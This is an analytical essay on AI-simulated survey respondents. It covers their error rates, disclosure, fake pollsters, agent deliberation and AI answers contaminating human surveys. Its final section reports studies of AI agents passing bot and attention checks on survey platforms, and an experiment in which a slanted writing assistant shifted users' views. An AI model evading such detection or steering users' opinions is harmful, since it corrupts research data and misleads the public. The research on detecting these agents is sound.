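Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarizes the company's earlier work, in which errors on frequently asked political questions were about 4 points overall and 10 points on average for subgroups, and could reach 30 points for the smallest subgroups. Some of that 30-point error is noise in the human data. A poll with 50 people from a small group has a margin of error of about 14 points for that group, so even a perfect simulation would often seem to miss by several points.

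Digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they copy, according to a study described in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), even though each has a real person's record to work from and should in theory do better. This is consistent with Ahn and colleagues' finding that little of a model's apparent accuracy about individuals remains once the average answer is removed.

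### Cost, refusals and fake respondents

The first practical reason to simulate respondents is that surveying real people is expensive. Tewari (2026), in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, partly because pollsters must contact more and more people to get enough answers. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its American panel, which accounts for people who declined to join or dropped out earlier as well as panel members who skip a survey.

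A low response rate makes a survey expensive, but it makes the result wrong only if respondents differ from nonrespondents in ways that weighting fails to correct. Dimock (2026) argues in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that polls have not become worse, and that much of the disappointment with them comes from the difficulty of predicting who will vote.

Refusals affect simulation too. Digital twins are modeled on people who agreed to give information about themselves, and Verasight calibrated its Senate personas partly to surveys. If people who distrust institutions avoid pollsters, they will also be missing from the data behind the personas. The model's training on other text might make up for this, but the errors for people who didn't vote in 2024 suggest that it has trouble simulating the less politically engaged.

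Fake respondents in human polls are a better argument for simulation. Many cheap polls use opt-in panels, where some participants give careless or invented answers to collect the reward, and AI programs can now do the same on a large scale. In a question-and-answer page from May 2026, Pew Research Center gives the hypothetical example of a person with five bot accounts that each take 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, which would earn $30,000 a month. If a third of a supposedly human sample is software, a client might reasonably prefer a simulation that is labeled as one.

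Cleaning up such a panel is difficult. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compares three ways of removing bogus respondents from a November 2024 survey. Trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat, but matching people to voter records didn't reduce the error. StatSocial's comparison with opt-in panels is therefore fair, though the figures are the company's own.

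But opt-in polls and simulations have overlapping weaknesses. Dimock notes that fake respondents particularly distort estimates for young people and Hispanic adults, and young people were also among the groups for which Verasight's synthetic voters were least accurate. A simulation built on opt-in data would also copy the fake answers. Selecting respondents at random is another way to prevent large-scale fraud. A member of Pew's panel has a single account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives about $11 for each, so cheating with AI would bring in around $22 a month. Panels like this cost more, and for some clients the choice is between a cheap poll and an even cheaper simulation, both flawed.

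The case for simulated respondents is strongest when they test drafts of a questionnaire, since real people still answer the final survey. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* recommends synthetic data for exploration, not as a replacement. Simulated respondents can reveal that a questionnaire skips a section by mistake or lacks an obvious answer option. They are less useful for predicting whether people will misunderstand a question, because models make different mistakes, as Wang's did with scales that had only numbers.

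A draft can also mislead a team about how many people to interview. For a margin of error of e, a survey needs about

n = (1.96 × σ / e)²

respondents, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose that real answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 and the team wants a margin of 0.1. It needs 1,537 people. If simulated answers have half the real spread, the formula gives only 384, and the finished survey will have a margin of 0.2. Teams should take the spread from earlier human surveys when they can.

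### Where surveys are scarce

Savings are largest where surveys are rare and hard to carry out. A survey of 60 countries would cost more than a million dollars at the price Tewari cites. Dimock reports that even in the United States, the rising cost of good polls has left some states and localities without reliable data.

These are also the places where models may be weakest. Pataranutaporn et al. and Jian et al. both found larger errors for poorer countries, and Ratto found larger errors for poorer people within rich countries. If nobody has surveyed a country recently, there is no way to see how wrong the simulation is, and the percentages the client receives for Chad look as precise as those for Canada.

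Where there is no survey, a rough estimate from a language model is sometimes better than none. An aid organization that has to choose between two slogans within days, for example, loses little by consulting a model first. But other rough estimates are usually available. In Wang's European data, the average of a country's neighbors was far more accurate than the language model. A random sample of 100 people also has a known margin of error of about 10 points, though a large one.

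The reply is stronger for models trained on surveys from elsewhere. Training on other countries' answers made Cao and colleagues' models much more accurate for African countries that were not in the training data. But the researchers could only establish this because real surveys existed in those African countries, and the training data came from real surveys too. If governments and foundations stopped paying for interviews because simulations seemed good enough, the data for training and checking those simulations would slowly go out of date.

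### Asking real people

Most of these objections would disappear if simulations became accurate enough, but one from Pew Research Center would remain. Pew accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more closely, but holds that polling is fundamentally a matter of asking real people what they think. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, takes a similar position in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. Both organizations run large panels of real people, so both have a stake in the question.

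The objection is weaker when the client only wants a prediction. A company that wants to know whether a new flavor of crisps will sell has no obligation to consult anyone, and it already relies on forecasts that involve no interviews. Verasight distinguishes predictions from measurements. A simulation is a prediction of what people would say, and there is nothing wrong with using one if its error is known and it is clearly labeled as a prediction.

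Pollsters also estimate the opinions of people they haven't interviewed. With multilevel regression and post-stratification, they can estimate support for a policy in a district where they have interviewed only a handful of people. They model how opinion varies with characteristics such as age, education and place, then weight the results by the makeup of the district's population. This method also relies on assumptions and can be wrong about unusual places, but it normally uses people's answers to the question being studied, so the estimate can change if opinion has changed since last year. Jonaitis and colleagues applied the same calculation to simulated answers, which can reflect such a change only if the model learned about it in training or the prompt describes it.

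Asking real people matters more when their answers are meant to influence a decision about them. If a health ministry asks villagers whether they can get to a clinic, one may answer that the bus stopped running in March. A model can't infer that from her age, religion and schooling, or from general knowledge about the country. Ratto's results suggest that this is a real weakness, since the models erased group differences in reports of access to services and other aspects of lived experience. Ratto warns of harm if organizations use current models to simulate particular groups when they design policy or give advice on health and employment.

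People who answer a government survey have a little influence over the result, and they can use it to disagree with what everyone expects of people like them. A perfectly accurate simulation would give the government the same percentages without giving anyone that opportunity. This argument won't persuade someone who sees a poll purely as a way to measure opinion, but someone who sees it as a modest form of consultation will think that even a perfect simulation is no substitute for asking people.

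### Labels and disclosure

Even an accurate simulation misleads readers who take it for a poll. Readers of the original Axios story had no way of knowing that Aaru's respondents were not people. A short label such as "AI simulation" would have made this clear.

Pew has one of the clearest written policies. Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the center doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. Its researchers may use AI to write analysis code or to sort people's written answers into categories, and they promise to describe any meaningful use in a report's methodology section. The policy covers only Pew's own work, so it doesn't bind the companies that sell simulated samples or the journalists who quote them.

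Readers need more than a label to judge how far to trust a number. For a human poll, careful readers look for the sample size, selection method, dates and question wording. In a simulation, the sample size means very little, as the runs with 500 and 5,000 agents showed. The model's name and version matter more. According to Verasight's review of earlier research, Bisbee and colleagues got different results from the same prompt over three months.

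The results also depend on the exact prompt. When Kennedy and colleagues changed only the order of the facts they gave a model about each respondent, the overall result could shift by ten points or more. Human polls are also sensitive to wording and order, but repeating one costs thousands of dollars, while a simulation can run fifty times in an afternoon. A company or campaign could therefore try many versions and publish the one it likes best. Readers would need to know how many versions the researchers tried and how much the results varied.

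It would also help to know what human data went into the simulation and when those people answered. The Senate personas relied on data from a 2024 election and party figures from 2026, so a reader who knew that could guess that recent changes of opinion might be missing. Sellers could also report their errors separately for each group they claim to represent, using questions whose results were unpublished when the model answered. StatSocial's 3.3-point error is an average across published benchmarks, so a client can't use it to judge how well the twins would answer a new question about a small group.

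## How simulated opinion could distort real public opinion

If a simulated survey reports 60% support for a policy that only 45% of people support, people who believe it will misjudge public opinion, but that error alone doesn't change their own views of the policy. For the simulation to change opinion itself, someone has to publish the result, readers have to mistake it for a poll, and some of them, or the politicians who represent them, have to adjust what they think or do. If later surveys record that adjustment, or later models learn from it, the simulation will look more accurate than it was.

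Reporters have documented simulated results that appeared in the news as polls. The evidence for the later steps by which such results could distort real opinion is mostly indirect. It comes from invented polls, people who write with AI, and AI programs that answer surveys meant for humans.

### Simulated results in the news

The Axios story that presented Aaru's agents as American adults covered a maternal health survey commissioned by Heartland Forward. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) reports that in this survey, 88% of Americans supposedly saw maternal mortality as a serious problem and 43.6% knew that the US rate is higher than in similar countries. The release disclosed in a note at the bottom that the survey used artificial agents.

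The 88% figure may well be close to the truth. The other figure is riskier because it concerns what people know, and a model that can give the right answer has to estimate how many people don't know it.

In another case that spring, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real people, according to *AI polls are fake polls* (2026). If 50% of the people and 80% of the agents supported a policy, the combined result would be 57%. The margin of error, calculated with the usual formula, would also fall from 5.1 points to 4.4, even though the pollster had interviewed no additional people.

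Readers can also get a wrong idea of who holds which opinion. The synthetic samples that Smith tested exaggerated differences between groups, which can make the other side look more extreme than it is. A simulation that understates differences between countries would instead lead readers to think those countries agree more than they do.

### Agreement among agents that never differed

A simulated citizens' assembly can make it seem that people with different views talked until they agreed. Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the positions may never have been far apart. The evidence comes from 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents rated statements about the topic and ranked several policies before and after two rounds of discussion. In a third of the runs, they answered twice without discussion.

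Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between participants' answers. Human assemblies started at 18.8 and fell to 17.6. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate started at 6.5 and ended at 6.8. Their answers were close together at the end because they had started that way.

The transcripts don't reveal the problem. An automated score from 0 to 4 for qualities such as justification and respect gave the agents 2.94, almost the same as the 2.98 for a large human deliberation. Flechtner therefore also used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which tests whether participants' reasons and policy preferences fit together:

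DRI = 1 − 2 × average of | r(reasons) − r(preferences) |, over all pairs of participants

For each pair of people, r(reasons) is the correlation between their ratings of the statements, and r(preferences) is the correlation between their policy rankings. If their reasons correlate at 0.6 and their preferences at 0.2, their index is 0.2. If both correlations are −0.5, the index is 1, so people can score well while disagreeing. Deliberation raised the index by about 0.10 in the human assemblies and by 0.03 among the agents with detailed instructions. It lowered the agents' index on contested topics such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

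The low starting diversity is not very surprising, because in most runs the five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, no personas and a temperature of zero. In a pilot of 60 runs, Flechtner gave agents value profiles based on real participants' answers, and their starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level. The objection is strongest, then, for panels without personas. But even in the pilot the index didn't improve. The agents' reasons became more similar but their preferences did not, whereas in the human assemblies preferences converged more.

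Anyone who publishes a simulated consensus could answer the objection by reporting how much the agents disagreed before they talked. They could do the same for simulated votes, such as those in the participatory budgeting test, where a low-diversity group concentrated its votes on a few projects.

### From a published number to a changed mind

Two invented pollsters in the 2026 American midterm campaign provide some evidence of what happens after a false number appears. Nobody has shown that either used AI simulation, but their readers, like readers of an unlabeled simulation, had no easy way to tell whether real people had been polled.

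In August, an unknown firm called Median Strategies posted poll results for three races. Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited her 12-point lead as a sign that her campaign was "gaining momentum" (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026, *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*). A few days later, the firm admitted that it had made up the results.

By then, some people had traded on them. On Kalshi, a prediction market where a contract pays $1 if the candidate wins, the price of a Bass contract rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. On Polymarket, a similar site, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favor. Trading had been thin until then, so a few people could move the price. The fake polls for Wisconsin and Nevada had no visible effect on either market.

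A market price reflects what traders think other people will do. A trader can become more confident that Bass will win without liking her any better, so the price change is evidence of a mistaken belief about what others will do, but not of a change in support.

The Wisconsin case is no clearer. Median showed Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in the Democratic primary for governor, but Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). A false lead can attract voters who want to back a winner, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect. It can also make the leader's supporters complacent or motivate the opponent's supporters. These effects could cancel out, and Hong was already the favorite before the fake poll.

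An experiment could separate the effects by randomly assigning people to see a human poll, a simulated poll labeled as such, an unlabeled simulated poll, or no poll. Researchers would then ask participants what they think of the policy and, separately, what they believe other people think of it. A published number could easily change people's beliefs about what others think without changing their own opinions.

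Poll aggregators, which collect and average polls, limited Median's reach by checking its polls before including them. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne left out its results because the firm hadn't disclosed who ran it. But Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, conceded that the polls might have been included if Median had given plausible answers to her questions.

In October, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it too had fabricated data. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that the firm described its work as an "experimental project" on the weaknesses of polling. This time several major aggregators had used the numbers, including the Times and FiftyPlusOne, whose investigation of the firm's raw data led to the admission.

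Wedgewood's numbers also reached chatbots. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a project that monitored how seven AI platforms answered voters' questions about 63 competitive races. The fake pollster turned up in answers about 15 of them. This shows that a false number can reach voters who never look at a polling site, but not that a model learned the polls in training, since the platforms may have found them online.

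Politicians could spread an error in simulated opinion further than ordinary readers do. Syracuse University professor Jennifer Stromer-Galley tells Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that she worries about political leaders who ask AI what the public thinks and then reflect the answer back to the public. Suppose a party drops a proposal because it polls badly with simulated voters. Real voters then hear less about it, and fewer of them may come to support it. This is plausible, but Stromer-Galley gives no example of a politician who has used AI this way.

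### How an error could reinforce itself

A small calculation shows what would follow if people did adjust. Suppose real support for a policy is 50%, a simulation always reports 60%, and each publication closes 5% of the gap between the two. After n publications,

support = 60 − 10 × 0.95ⁿ

After ten publications, support is 54%. A human survey would now show that the simulation was off by 6 points instead of 10, and its developers might conclude that it had predicted the change in opinion.

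If the developers instead updated the simulation after every survey but never removed its 10-point bias, it would always overstate support by 10 points. Real support would then rise by half a point with each publication and wouldn't level off at 60%. The 5% figure is invented, however, and these results depend on it. If people ignore polls when they form their opinions, the figure is zero, and the simulation misreports public opinion without changing it. If people react against apparent majorities, the figure is negative.

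FiftyPlusOne warns of another feedback loop, in which nobody has to change their mind. If simulations learn from polls and polls include simulated answers, the two can agree with each other while losing touch with the public. Averaging wouldn't help much, because it works only if different polls make different mistakes. If n polls each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

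σ × √[1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

If 16 polls each have a typical error of 4 points, their average is typically off by about 1 point when the errors are unrelated and by 2.9 points when they correlate at 0.5. Human polls share errors too, and they leaned the same way in the 2026 Senate races. But simulations that run on the same few models and learn from the same polls probably share more.

### When people write with AI

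Even without simulated polls, AI can also make people's own words more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that language models are making language, perspectives and ways of reasoning more uniform. They describe a loop in which models tend to produce common phrasings and ideas, users adopt them, and the resulting text shapes both later models and what people consider normal.

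In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants wrote with an assistant that the researchers had designed to take a positive or negative view, and their own survey answers afterward moved toward that view. An ordinary assistant has no deliberate slant, so its effect could be weaker.

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, about a favorite food, a favorite public figure, a favorite festival and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants in each group got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers then compared the texts' embeddings and trained a simple classifier to predict each writer's country.

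| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Country guessed correctly, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Country guessed correctly, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The emails changed most. When people wrote them with AI, the classifier was little better at identifying the writer's group than always guessing the larger group, which would be right about 55% of the time. The suggestions also moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unaided writing more than they moved Americans' writing toward Indians' unaided writing, though both effects were small.

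The evidence that people's choices changed is much weaker. The model always suggested Christmas first as a festival, yet hardly more Indians chose it with AI suggestions than without. Three essays by Indians who had AI suggestions named sushi as a favorite food, compared with none by those who didn't, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

GPT-4o wrote about 53% of the text in Indian participants' essays and 42% in American participants' essays, so some of the added similarity comes from the same model writing parts of both. The statistical test treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether participants wrote differently once the suggestions stopped.

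The review and the experiment don't cover simulated polls, but they are relevant because researchers also study public opinion through social media posts and open-ended survey answers. If people in two countries write these with the same assistant, their views may look more alike than they are. No one knows whether the views themselves converge over the years, and Sourati and colleagues say the long-term studies needed to track such changes are missing.

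### AI-written answers in human surveys

Human surveys are the main way to detect errors in a simulation, but AI can contaminate them too. In 2025, Westwood showed that an AI agent could give coherent survey answers and pass checks meant to catch inattentive people and machines. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, investigated how common such agents are in practice. (This is not the team that built the multilingual society.)

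They chose five tests that nearly all real people passed. Of the 211 people they surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The rate was 8.6% on Verasight, whose human polls were the benchmark for several simulations. People who look up answers or paste in text can also fail, so not every failure comes from a machine.

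The suspect answers changed the result of the last question, which asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. On the Mechanical Turk service, removing the suspect answers cut the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which no longer differed clearly from the in-person result. But AI users are especially likely to differ from other people on this question, so the effect on questions about trade or religion could be smaller.

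A few false answers can change which candidate leads a close poll. *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish* (Hickey, 2025) looks at seven national polls from before the 2024 American election, each with about 1,600 respondents, and finds that between 10 and 52 AI respondents would have reversed which candidate was ahead. This result depends as much on how close the polls were as on AI, because 10 extra answers change a candidate's lead by only about 0.6 points.

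Fully automated answers are only part of the problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This is compatible with the 6% failure rate on the same platform, because copying text doesn't prove AI use, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers.

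If AI writes some of the survey answers attributed to humans, a simulation that sounds like AI will seem to match people better than it does. The World Values Survey is less exposed to this problem than online panels because most of its interviews take place face to face.

Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues take a more measured view in *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research* (*Nature*, 2026). They accept that synthetic respondents pose a real risk and that generative AI is changing every stage of survey work unusually fast, but they point out that survey research has adapted to new technology many times before. The failure rate on Prolific was low and wasn't clearly higher than among people surveyed in person, which gives this view some support. One agent escaped detection on every test it attempted, but its designer knew the tests in advance, and running it cost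 $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. That loss would deter someone who wanted the payment, though perhaps not someone who wanted to change the result.
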